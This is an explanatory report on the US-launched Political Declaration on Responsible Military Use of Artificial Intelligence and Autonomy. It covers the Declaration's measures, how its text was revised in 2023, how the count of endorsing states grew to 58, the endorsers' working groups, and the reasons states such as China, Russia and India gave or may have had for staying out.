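# How many states have endorsed the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy

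## What is the Declaration, and what does a state promise by endorsing it?

By the usual count, 58 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Declaration), a two-page text that the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. The figure counts governments that have publicly stated their support, because there is no treaty to sign. Official statements have not always been clear on whether it includes the United States. The Declaration covers armed forces' use of AI for any purpose, from picking targets to running a payroll.

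The State Department presented the first version of the Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023, the last day of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands organised with South Korea. By then governments had spent years in a UN expert group in Geneva discussing autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. They had not agreed even on a definition. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, a clear majority of states wanted a binding instrument. The United States opposed one and preferred statements of how existing law applies. The Declaration extends that approach from weapons to all military AI. Campaigners for a treaty objected at once, and an official of the Stop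 Killer Robots coalition called it “the most backwards position seen from any state, in years”.

Little in the text was new to the Pentagon. The US Department of Defense had adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. In January 2023, three weeks before the summit, it had updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise “appropriate levels of human judgment” over the use of force. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, examine the revised text paragraph by paragraph and trace some of it to these sources. Steene is a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the Declaration, so this is close to a drafter's account. It is also an advocate's account, since both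 say they want to promote the text. They derive the measure on bias almost word for word from the department's principle of equity. For the measure on senior oversight, they point to the reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires before formal development of most autonomous weapons and again before fielding. A state that endorses the Declaration is largely agreeing that American policy would also be sound policy for its own forces.

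### The Call to Action is a different text

The summit in The Hague also produced a joint statement, which press accounts often confuse with the Declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has 25 points and is open to companies, universities and international organisations as well as governments. Most of the points recognise, acknowledge or invite something. One of the firmer ones is a promise to “work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable” for decisions in which militaries use AI. None commits a military to test a system before fielding it.

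About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported the Call to Action, as the South China Morning Post reported in *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*; the organisers had not invited Russia. No state other than the United States publicly signed on to the original February version of the Declaration, as Depp (2024) points out in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*. But the trade outlet MeriTalk reported that the State Department had unveiled it “in conjunction with other endorsing nation states”.

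Some accounts make the more consequential mistake of carrying China over from one list to the other. China is not among the endorsers named in the U.S. State Department's November announcement, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Paul Dean, a senior arms control official, told reporters in the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024) that the group “does not include China”. The Potomac Officers Club's *State Department* item misinterpreted an early total of 47 endorsing states as nearly all of the fifty US states.

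### Ten measures and six promises

Governments today endorse the November 2023 text, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan reproduces in full in *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Its closing paragraph loosely defines AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, and describes autonomy as a spectrum. The core of the text is ten measures, lettered A to J, that states “should” take.

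Three of the measures concern institutions and law. Military organisations should adopt and implement the principles (A). States should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI within international law, and should consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians (B). Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications, including weapons (C).

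Two of the Declaration's measures concern people. Relevant personnel should exercise appropriate care (measure E). Those who use a system, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its limits and to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking about it (measure G).

The other five are closer to engineering:

- Minimise unintended bias (D).
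- Develop systems with methods, data sources and documentation that the state's own defence personnel can audit (F).
- Give each system explicit, well-defined uses, and design it for those uses (H).
- Test it rigorously across its whole life, and check that a system which keeps learning has not lost critical safety features (I).
- Build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves (J).

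The measures are looser than they first look. According to Steene and Jenks, legal reviews are only one way to satisfy measure B; training in the law of armed conflict or a channel for reporting violations would also count. Measure D covers only “unintended” bias because some bias is deliberate, as when an army tunes a promotion-screening tool to favour officers with language skills. Testing under measure I should be more rigorous where a failure would be worse. Six of the ten measures use some form of the word “appropriate”, and each government judges for itself what is appropriate. None of the measures bans a weapon or requires a person to approve each strike.

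The Declaration lists measures that states “should” take, then six things that endorsing states “will” do. They will implement the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI. They will make their commitment public and release “appropriate information” about implementation. They will also support other appropriate efforts towards responsible and lawful use, continue discussions among themselves, promote effective implementation while refining the measures or adding new ones, and promote the measures to the rest of the world, including in other forums. Only the first promise bears directly on what a military does with its equipment. The second is the most likely to leave a public record.

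### What changed between February and November 2023

The February version had twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists in full. The November list has ten, leaving out the passage on nuclear weapons and a practice of continued discussion. The practice of continued discussion moved into the six promises, so Depp is not quite right that the drafters abandoned it entirely, although a line about applying the practices to exports of military AI did disappear.

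The drafters also reworded most of what remained. These are the changes with some substance:

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | “effective steps” so that AI “will only be used” lawfully | “appropriate steps” so that AI “will be used” lawfully; states also consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Principles | States “adopt, publish, and implement” principles | Military organisations “adopt and implement these principles” |
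| Care by personnel | Includes “appropriate levels of human judgment” | Phrase removed |
| Audit | Methods and data are “auditable” | They are “transparent to and auditable by” the state's relevant defence personnel |
| Training | Personnel understand capabilities and limits | Adds automation bias |
| Switching off | Systems have the ability to disengage or deactivate | Disengaging or deactivating is one example of a response |

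Depp's view that every wording change is either an improvement or very minor seems too generous. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is the central phrase of Directive 3000.09, and without it, human judgment is covered only by the measure on training and a preamble that mentions a "responsible human chain of command and control". Depp sees a stronger commitment on auditing because the text now requires transparency too. But Steene and Jenks explain that the drafters did not intend anyone outside a state's own defence establishment to be able to audit anything, so the new wording also rules out external audits, which the old wording had left possible. The mention of automation bias is a real improvement, since it identifies a specific way in which human control can become a formality.

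The nuclear passage drew more attention than any other part of the February text. Under it, states should keep "human control and involvement" in every critical step of preparing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called it a cardinal proposal. Even Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* called it perhaps the most notable provision.

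Depp attributes the cut to the states that the United States was trying to recruit, many of which felt that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. If that is right, the objection came from governments that dislike nuclear weapons, and the United States had not changed its position. Later US statements fit this explanation. In his 2024 briefing, Dean did not discuss the cut, but he said the United States would “never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI”, had said so publicly together with Britain and France, and would welcome the same statement from China and Russia.

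Depp finds the omission understandable and expects it to have little effect on American policy, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already contains the commitment. He still considers it a loss because the provision would have helped keep signatories from taking dangerous steps, and he wants the United States to pursue it among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The loss is probably smaller than he suggests, because the only nuclear-armed endorsers are the United States, Britain and France, and all three have made the pledge elsewhere. The states that the provision would have newly constrained had not endorsed either version of the Declaration.

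The text that the second REAIM summit adopted in Seoul in September 2024 has wording on human control very similar to the Declaration's, and China did not sign it, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This understanding between the two leaders does not make China an endorser of the Declaration.

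### What endorsement involves in practice

A government endorses the Declaration by stating that it does, and no parliament has to ratify it. Steene and Jenks stress that the Declaration neither adds to a state's obligations under international law nor alters them. It sets no deadline for implementing its measures, creates no inspection body or reporting format, and has no penalty for a state that endorses it and then does nothing.

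US officials defended this as a question of timing. Mallory Stewart, then assistant secretary of state for arms control, told Kimball and Giacomo in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024) that she could “eventually” see a place for a binding agreement. But she said governments have no agreed definition of AI, and a treaty might write into law a description of the technology that soon becomes outdated. These are fair reasons not to write a treaty quickly, but they do not explain why a non-binding text could not have asked endorsers for, say, an annual report in a common format.

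The Declaration has no enforcement mechanism, but its endorsers were to hold meetings. They held their first plenary in Washington in the spring of 2024 and set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain chaired the group on assurance (technical grounds for confidence that a system is reliable), Canada and Portugal chaired the one on accountability, and Austria led the third. It is doubtful how much of this survives. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, written by Horowitz and Kahn just after the 2026 REAIM summit, describes the United States as stepping back from leadership on military AI and refers to the Declaration's capacity-building as work "previously done".

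Suppose an endorsing state wants to field software that scans drone video and marks probable enemy tanks, leaving an officer to approve each strike. The army first writes down what the software is for, perhaps spotting tanks in open country by day (measure H), because most of the other measures depend on this. Lawyers review that use (B) and might ask whether the software could also flag ambulances. A senior official oversees development and deployment (C). The developers look for skewed training data, such as too few images of the tractors that local farmers drive (D), and document their data and methods so that the army's own auditors can follow them (F). Testers measure how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, and test again after each update (I). Engineers give the unit a way to shut the software off (J). The officers learn where it fails and practise disagreeing with it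 (G), and everyone involved exercises appropriate care (E). Under measure A, the army adopts all of these steps as policy instead of leaving them to individual teams.

Now the front moves into a city, and a commander wants the same software to find pickup trucks carrying fighters. Stewart said the Declaration should prevent almost this case, in which a military designs AI for one use and then switches it to another without changing anything. Under H and I, the army should define the new use and test the software for it before relying on the results, though in wartime it will feel strong pressure not to wait.

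An outsider could check almost none of this. Stewart's example of a verifiable promise was a ban on destructive anti-satellite tests, because anyone with the right sensors can detect the missile launch and the debris. A recognition model produces no such signal. The defence ministry holds the written definition of the model's use, the legal review, the error rates and the senior official's decision, and it decides how much of them is "appropriate information" to release. The officer's habits are even harder to check, because to find out whether approval had become automatic, even the army's own auditors would need a record of how long each recommendation stayed on the screen before someone accepted it. None of the ten measures specifically requires the army to keep that record.

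## How many states have endorsed it, and when did they join?

The US State Department has published a list of the states that have endorsed the Declaration. The latest known version, dated 27 November 2024, has 58 states. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing on autonomous weapons for members of the US Congress, gives that date. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, cites the State Department for the same total at the end of December 2024.

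The number in use today is therefore two years old. The Congressional Research Service had no newer figure when it updated its briefing in March 2026, and no government is known to have withdrawn. Israel told the UN in 2025 that it had “recently endorsed” the Declaration. If it endorsed after the list's last date, the total is at least 59.

### From one state to 58

The United States was the only endorser when it issued the first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, invited all states to join at the time, according to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023). No other state publicly did so for more than eight months.

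Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsers in London on 1 November 2023. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) of that day reports that 31 nations “have joined the United States”, for a total of 32. On 13 November the State Department named 46 governments, including its own. Nine days later Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, a Pentagon news item, gave the number as 47 and attributed it to the State Department's announcement of the week before. Either one more state joined within days or someone miscounted.

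After that the total rose slowly. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* reports that Michael Horowitz, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, put it at 51 “including the United States” on 9 January 2024. By the endorsers' first plenary in March it was 54, according to the law firm Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) gives the same total, counting 53 nations besides the United States.

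| Date | Endorsing states, counting the United States | Added since the row above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2023 | 1 | – | Reuters; Depp |
| 1 November 2023 | 32 | 31 | White House; Steene and Jenks |
| 13 November 2023 | 46 | 14 | U.S. State Department |
| 22 November 2023 | 47 | 1 | Vergun |
| 9 January 2024 | 51 | 4 | DefenseScoop |
| 19–20 March 2024 | 54 | 3 | Akin; Breaking Defense |
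| 27 November 2024 | 58 | 4 | Congressional Research Service |
| End of December 2024 | 58 | 0 | Palayer and Bruun |

Neither Vergun nor the Congressional Research Service specifies whether the total of 58 includes the United States. It very probably does, because the totals of 51 and 54 include it and 58 continues the same series. If it doesn't, the total would be 59, or 60 if a late endorsement by Israel is added.

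### Why other totals are in circulation

Most of the disagreement comes from whether writers count the United States, which both wrote and endorsed the text. CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* treats the 1 November figure of 31 as including the United States, which makes its total one country too low. Wang's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* uses the figure without the United States for the 13 November announcement. The Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use* has the right total in its headline, but its opening sentence refers to South Korea, the United States “and 46 other countries”, which would make 48.

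Officials have also given inconsistent counts. At a U.S. State Department briefing after the plenary, Paul Dean referred to a text that "we and now 54 partners" had endorsed, which makes 55 states including the United States. Later in the same briefing, the endorsers were described as a "group of 54 countries", which matches the figures from the plenary.

Other totals were out of date when they appeared. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, gave 49 on 21 January, twelve days after Horowitz had said 51. Kahn's starting figure for November was 31, so the 49 may also leave out the United States, but including it would only raise the total to 50.

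The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that “approximately 60 states” had endorsed the declaration as of November 2024, which is almost certainly 58 rounded up. The rounded figure is easy to confuse with two others, because 60 countries attended the plenary, many of which had not endorsed the declaration, and roughly 60 governments backed the REAIM Call to Action.

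A usable count therefore needs a date and has to make clear whether it includes the United States. Kosovo was on the State Department's list in November 2023, so it belongs in the total of endorsers, but it is not a UN member and does not belong in a share of UN members. About three in ten UN members have endorsed the Declaration. If the 58 endorsers include Kosovo and the rest are all UN members, the share is 57 of 193, or 29.5%. Wrongly counting Kosovo as a UN member raises it only to 30.1%. The highest plausible total, 60 endorsers including Kosovo, gives 30.6%.

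### A jump, then a trickle

Fifty-seven governments have joined the United States in endorsing the declaration. Of these, 45 had done so by 13 November 2023, within two weeks of the first announcement. The other twelve took just over a year, with eight joining in the four months before the end of the plenary and four in the eight months after it.

The number jumped partly because the United States held the endorsements and announced them together at a single launch. Foreign and defence ministries usually take more than a few days to clear a text on military policy, so most of the 45 must have been considering it well before November.

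It is harder to determine why these states changed their minds between February and November. Palayer and Bruun attribute the revision, including the cut to the nuclear passage, to the poor response to the first version. The timing is consistent with the new wording having persuaded states to join, since 31 had endorsed it on the day it was announced. But the United States negotiated the revision with the governments it hoped to recruit, and governments that have argued over a text are more likely to sign it, whatever the final wording. The dates don't show whether the new wording or the negotiation persuaded them.

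Leaders and reporters had already gathered for Britain's AI Safety Summit that week, and Harris used the attention to call on other states to join the Political Declaration. The summit probably did little else for it. The summit's own statement, the Bletchley Declaration, applied only to commercial uses of AI, as Kahn points out, so a government could sign one text without taking any view on the other.

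The plenary then gave US diplomats a deadline for gaining more endorsements. In January Horowitz said he hoped “even more will come on board” before the plenary, and three more states did. American officials also cared about which states joined. Kahn quotes one who wanted “not just a NATO buy-in” but support from Asia and Latin America, and Horowitz was proud that the endorsers were “not just the usual suspects”.

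Depp credits US diplomacy after the November announcement with almost doubling the original 31 endorsements. That slightly overstates the increase, which was from 31 to 53, and probably dates the effort too late. Of the 22 governments that joined between 1 November and the plenary, 14 did so in the first twelve days, when most must have been finishing approvals already under way. The most important lobbying took place before the endorsements were public. By the spring of 2024, the United States had probably signed up most of the states that needed little persuading.

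### What the endorsers did together

The plenary met near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries. Breaking Defense reported that 46 of these countries, including the United States, had endorsed the declaration and 14 were observers that had not. Eight of the 54 endorsers therefore did not attend, although this was the first of the meetings that endorsers had committed to hold. Only four more states joined between the plenary and late November, so at least ten of the 14 observers had still not endorsed the declaration by then.

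The agenda relied heavily on American practice. Matthew Kuan Johnson of the Pentagon's AI office presented the office's Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide that takes officials from general principles to specific checks on a system. Madeline Mortelmans, an acting assistant secretary of defense, said the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper" and the aim was to build states' ability to meet its standards. She also said the United States could learn from others, citing Ukraine's experience of using AI and autonomy in combat.

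The three working groups divided nearly all of the Declaration's measures among themselves:

| Working group | Chairs | Measures it took on |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses (H), testing (I), safeguards such as switching a system off (J) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Appropriate care (E), auditable methods and data (F), training (G) |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews (B), senior oversight (C), unintended bias (D) |

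Nobody seems to have taken on measure A, under which military organisations adopt and implement the principles. This is a significant gap, because a group working on measure A would have had to ask each endorser whether it had adopted and implemented them. The Americans kept the most technical measures, where Mortelmans said they thought they had most to offer.

The groups were to work for a year and report to a second conference in 2025, at a place still to be decided. Dean called the March meeting the "first annual" plenary. According to Palayer and Bruun, the groups were to hold technical exchanges, share good practice and develop technical standards. The last joint activity on record is a UN side event on 29 October 2024 about putting the Declaration into practice.

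A second plenary does not appear to have taken place. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the following year's SIPRI chapter, covers the diplomacy of military AI in 2025 in enough detail to note that the third REAIM summit was postponed from September to the following February, but it reports no meeting of the Declaration's endorsers. Neither SIPRI chapter mentions a standard or a report from any of the three groups. The groups may have continued to exchange papers in private. Mallory Stewart had described closed-door talks between governments as the main advantage of the format, but this privacy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a group is still active.

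### US policy since January 2025

The second conference would have fallen in the first year of Donald Trump's new administration, which has shown little interest in the Declaration. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General collected governments' views on military AI. His report prints replies from 31 member states, but none from the United States. Endorsers promise to promote the Declaration's measures in other forums, and the UN process was well suited to that. The report lists the Declaration among existing initiatives, as Bruun and colleagues note, but it also includes the objection that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the field and weaken more inclusive efforts.

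The administration set out its position on 27 October 2025 in the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), which an American delegate was to deliver to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. It calls efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies “counterproductive”, rejects “centralized control and global governance over AI”, and claims that the United States continues “to set the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI”. The statement does not mention the Declaration, and nothing in this policy requires the United States to leave it. The Declaration is non-binding and lets each government judge its own compliance, so it is about as far from centralised control as an international commitment can get. The previous administration could have made the “gold standard” claim in almost the same words,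 but its officials would then have asked other states to endorse the Declaration.

US domestic policy has also changed. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced one from the Biden administration. The new memorandum orders an updated directive on autonomy in weapon systems, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. The current directive, 3000.09, was one of the sources of the Declaration, so the update could, but need not, move American practice away from the text that 57 other governments endorsed. The fact sheet calls for fielded systems to be “robust, steerable, controllable” and for clear lines of accountability, which is close to what the Declaration asks for on testing and safeguards. It does not mention the Declaration either.

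In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn wrote about the Declaration's capacity-building in the past tense and suggested that the REAIM summits might take over some of it, but neither wrote that the United States had withdrawn. Their use of the past tense carries some weight because Horowitz was the Pentagon official who had announced the total of 51 two years earlier, and Kahn had been one of the Declaration's warmest supporters in print.

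The administration appears not to have renounced or repeated the endorsement. The State Department announcements of the November launch and the plenary that Palayer and Bruun link to are in the department's archive for 2021 to 2025, but US departments routinely archive old pages when a new president takes office. The Declaration has no clause on expiry or withdrawal, so the United States remains an endorser until it announces otherwise.

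There is no public sign that anyone still maintains the process, so the count may be out of date. A treaty usually has a depositary, an office that must record each new party even if it opposes the treaty. The Declaration has only the State Department's list. The count has not changed since November 2024, which could mean that no government has endorsed the Declaration since then or that the State Department has stopped adding names.

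## Which states endorsed, which stayed out, and why?

The firmly established endorsers are the 46 governments, including its own, that the U.S. State Department listed on 13 November 2023. Thirty-six are European, counting Türkiye, Cyprus, Armenia and Georgia. The list included every European Union member except Poland and every NATO member except Poland and Norway.

| Region | Endorsers on 13 November 2023 | Of these, NATO members or US treaty allies in the Pacific | Known to have joined since |
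|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 36 | 27 | – |
| North America | 2 | 2 | – |
| Asia and the Pacific | 4 | 3 | New Zealand |
| Africa | 4 | 0 | – |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 0 | Dominican Republic, Peru |
| Middle East | 0 | 0 | Bahrain, Israel |
| Total | 46 | 32 | 5 |

Depp's March 2024 description of the endorsers as a wide geographic mix, more than half of them European, understates Europe's share. Even if none of the later joiners were European, Europe would still account for 36 of the 58 endorsers. He is right that the group extends beyond US treaty allies, but nine of the 14 endorsers outside those alliances in November 2023 were also European, including neutral Austria, Ireland and Malta, and Sweden, which was about to join NATO.

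Libya, Liberia, Malawi and Morocco were surprising endorsers, and the Dominican Republic had joined them by March 2024. None of the five is a leading developer of military AI. None replied when the UN asked governments for their views on the subject in 2025, so we can only guess at their motives. The State Department was offering endorsers expert exchanges and help with capacity-building and asked for very little in return, which may have persuaded them.

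Only some of the states that joined after the November list are easy to name. Bahrain had almost certainly endorsed by March 2024, since Akin lists it among the chairs of the endorsers' working groups. New Zealand and Peru describe their own endorsements in the United Nations Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025, A/80/78). New Zealand joined in 2024, and Peru endorsed after attending the first plenary as an observer. At least 16 of the governments that submitted replies for the report are endorsers.

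Norway, Poland and Ukraine were the other notable states that had not endorsed the Declaration in November 2023, and it is unclear whether any of them has since. Norway had still not endorsed it by 26 March 2024, when Depp called Norway a top priority for American diplomacy. It may have been one of the last four states to join the list, may have joined later, or may still not have endorsed. Norway's 2025 reply to the UN sets out national principles much like the Declaration's, on training, defined uses and testing across a system's life, but does not mention the Declaration. Several endorsers mention it in their replies, so the omission is weak evidence that Norway has not endorsed.

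Endorsing states that explain their decision give practical reasons. New Zealand says its forces intend to use AI and to stay interoperable with their partners. Depp makes the same point from the American side, arguing that allies may refuse to work alongside autonomous systems they consider unsafe. He therefore wanted the Philippines to sign, because the United States hopes to base such systems there. The declaration contained little that was new for Singapore, which had announced its own principles for military AI in 2021. Those principles already covered well-defined uses, testing, unintended bias and documentation.

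### Weighing the list by military spending

About three in ten UN members have endorsed the Declaration, but on rough figures for recent years they account for well over half of the world's military spending. The United States alone accounts for about a third. The other endorsers, which include nearly all other NATO members as well as Japan, South Korea and Australia, account for roughly a quarter.

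These proportions shift every year, and the uncertainty over Poland and Ukraine, both heavy spenders, affects them more than it affects a count of states. Military spending is also a crude proxy for military AI. Still, the endorsers' majority depends on the United States, which wrote the text. The biggest spenders outside the group are China, which ranks second worldwide, followed by Russia and India.

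### Israel is no longer a holdout

Israel was not on the November 2023 list of endorsers, and on 26 March 2024 Depp still counted it as a non-endorser, along with India and Pakistan. Both sources are now out of date on Israel. In a reply to the UN dated 10 April 2025, Israel wrote that it had “recently endorsed” the Declaration and looked forward to “joining future meetings of this initiative”.

So Israel endorsed at some point in the year or so between Depp's article and Israel's reply. The word "recently" suggests that it did so towards the end of that period, and the line about future meetings suggests that it had not yet attended one as an endorser. It is still unclear whether Israel is among the 58 states on the list of 27 November 2024. The same is true of Peru, whose account gives no date beyond "subsequently". If both joined after that list, the total is 60.

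Israel also listed practical measures that states should take, in wording close to the Declaration's. The list includes three of the Declaration's ten measures: legal reviews (B), senior oversight (C) and appropriate care by personnel (E). Israel's version of measure B omits the line about using AI to protect civilians, although Israel argues elsewhere in the reply that AI may help armies comply with humanitarian law. The list does not cover bias, auditable data, training, defined uses, testing or the ability to switch a system off.

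Israel endorsed the whole text and introduces its list as "among" the measures states should take, so its omissions are not a formal reservation. But the list leaves out every measure on how engineers build and test a system, which would be the most awkward measures for a military already using AI.

Israel does not say why it joined, but its general position suggests that a non-binding American text that bans nothing would suit it. Israel asks for a “pragmatic, balanced and incremental approach” and warns against stigmatising the technology.

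### What the non-endorsers say

China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran and Brazil are not on the November 2023 list. There is no sign that any of them has joined since, and statements by Russia and Iran to the UN in 2025 make it very unlikely that those two have.

All six governments except Brazil replied to the Secretary-General. China, India, Pakistan and Iran do not mention the Declaration by name in their replies, and Russia directs its criticism at the REAIM summits. The replies are therefore better evidence of what these governments think about such texts than of why they declined this one. A dash in the table means the government did not address the point.

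| State | Wants the work done in UN forums | Objects to “responsible use” | Wants a binding instrument | Distrusts Western-led texts | Rejects new limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| Russia | Yes, existing ones | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | – | No | – | – | – |
| Pakistan | Yes | No | Yes, on autonomous weapons | – | No |
| Iran | Yes | Yes | Yes | In general terms | No |
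| Brazil | No reply | No reply | No reply | No reply | No reply |

**A preference for UN forums** is the most common reason for staying out, and Pakistan makes the fullest case for it. Pakistan sees some value in initiatives outside the UN, but says they lack “universal participation and formal multilateral legitimacy” and could fragment the field. It would divide the work among existing bodies, with the Conference on Disarmament addressing nuclear risks, the Disarmament Commission writing guidelines on responsible military use, and the CCW expert group continuing to handle autonomous weapons. China wants rules based on “universal participation and broad consensus”. Iran would accept only a UN process that works by consensus, which would give every participating state, including Iran, a veto.

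Egypt, also missing from the 2023 list, calls the UN the “only effective and inclusive platform” for writing such rules. A government could in principle hold this view and still endorse the Declaration, since endorsers promise to promote its measures in other forums. The complaint is more that governments outside the negotiations received a finished document they had not helped write.

Russia and Iran object to the concept of “responsible use”. Russia says it rests on “highly controversial criteria that are not known to international law”. It also dismisses traceability, explainability and “meaningful human control” as notions that politicise the discussion. Iran calls “responsible application” too abstract and proposes “peaceful application” instead.

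Russia's list of ways to control AI weapons is surprisingly close to the Declaration. It includes realistic testing, trained operators, limits on the types of target, and the ability to intervene and deactivate a system. Russia and the endorsers could probably agree on a short text about these technical measures. Iran's disagreement is more fundamental, because it thinks it is premature to say that international humanitarian law applies fully to AI, while the Declaration starts from the position that military AI must comply with that law.

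The other three governments that replied do not object to the word "responsible". India says it is "committed to the responsible use of AI in the military domain", and China asks all countries to take a "prudent and responsible" attitude.

Pakistan and Iran both favour a binding treaty, but they differ on what it should cover. Pakistan wants a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would prohibit autonomous weapons which operate without human control or cannot comply with humanitarian law. The protocol would not cover logistics, intelligence or most other military uses of AI, so it does not compete directly with the Declaration. Iran prefers binding arrangements on military AI in general, “as opposed to norm-setting or political instruments”. That position excludes the Declaration because it is a political instrument, regardless of the measures it contains.

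El Salvador, which does not list the Declaration among the initiatives it has joined, also wants binding law eventually. But it argues that the technology is developing faster than states can negotiate treaties, so they should start with responsible behaviour and build legal commitments from there. As a US official, Mallory Stewart made almost the same argument for the Declaration, so a government can accept the American reasoning without endorsing the Declaration.

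**Distrust of a Western-led text** is explicit only in Russia's reply. Russia criticises the “non-inclusive” REAIM summits organised by “a group of Western States” and warns against using alternative forums to consolidate unilateral approaches. The Declaration fits that description at least as well as the summits do. Russia adds that such forums exclude main developers of AI weapons, and names itself as one. China says, less directly, that AI must not become a tool for “pursuing hegemony”, a word Beijing often uses for American power, but does not name the United States.

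**Unwillingness to accept limits** is the reason outsiders most often suspect, and again only Russia states it openly. It sees "no convincing grounds for imposing any new restrictions or prohibitions" on AI weapons, and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. The declaration imposes no hard limits, so this objection alone is a poor reason to refuse it. Russia more plausibly fears what might follow, since it also opposes agreeing on norms or "rules of conduct" at this stage.

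### China, India and Brazil have not explained themselves

Explanations of why China stayed out rest on inference. Wang reported in November 2023 that analysts thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises a fuller explanation, by Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang, of why China did not sign the text of the February 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña. Jin cited the vagueness of “responsible use”, the lack of anything to offset the early movers' lead, and China's need for room to develop its own systems while it catches up.

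These reasons come from a journalist writing about a different document. The official Chinese account of the same summit gives none of them and repeats China's usual themes of prudence, human control and multilateralism. The complaint about vagueness is also hard to reconcile with China's support for the 2023 REAIM Call to Action, which was vaguer than the Declaration. The second and third reasons are more plausible.

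China's reply to the UN suggests another reason for staying out. Its first demand is that countries, and above all the major powers, should “refrain from seeking absolute military superiority through AI”. The Declaration contains no such commitment, so by endorsing it China would be backing an American text that omits what it most wants from the United States.

India is the most puzzling of the six, because nothing in its reply conflicts with the Declaration. It is developing a framework for trustworthy AI in defence with five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It wants rules to address how armies use AI rather than the technology itself, which is roughly the Declaration's approach. It also wants the rules to respect “national jurisdiction and competence”.

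One guess is that India stayed out because it avoids wording that might later become an obligation. Bruun and colleagues report that in the CCW expert group in 2025, India had reservations about the phrase “context-appropriate human control and judgment”, partly because it was unclear at which stages such control would be necessary. But Israel, which had endorsed the Declaration, had reservations too. India's long habit of keeping its distance from other powers' initiatives may explain its decision just as well, though neither explanation comes from India.

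Brazil has not said why it stayed out of the Declaration, so its reasons can only be inferred from its conduct. In September 2025 it delivered a joint statement in the CCW expert group for 42 states that were ready to negotiate a new instrument on autonomous weapons. The statement is weak evidence that Brazil stayed out because it prefers a treaty. It left open whether the new instrument should be binding, and at least 21 of the 42 states, including France, Germany and Spain, had endorsed the Declaration.

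### Austria takes both routes

Austria is the clearest example of a government that supports both the Declaration and a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. It endorsed the Declaration by November 2023 and has sponsored all three UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, from 2023 to 2025. In its reply to the UN, Austria calls for a legally binding instrument on those weapons and also describes its work as co-chair of the Declaration's oversight group, where Germany has been helping it collect good practice.

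Austria treats autonomous weapons as a specific problem that needs law, and the rest of military AI as a separate, wider and faster-moving subject on which governments can usefully compare methods. Austrian officials can therefore help other armies with legal reviews under the Declaration while arguing for a ban on some of the weapons under review.

In May 2023, Peru co-sponsored a draft protocol on autonomous weapons with 13 other governments. It later endorsed the Declaration, but only after watching the plenary. The Philippines co-sponsored the same draft but had not endorsed the Declaration when Depp wrote.

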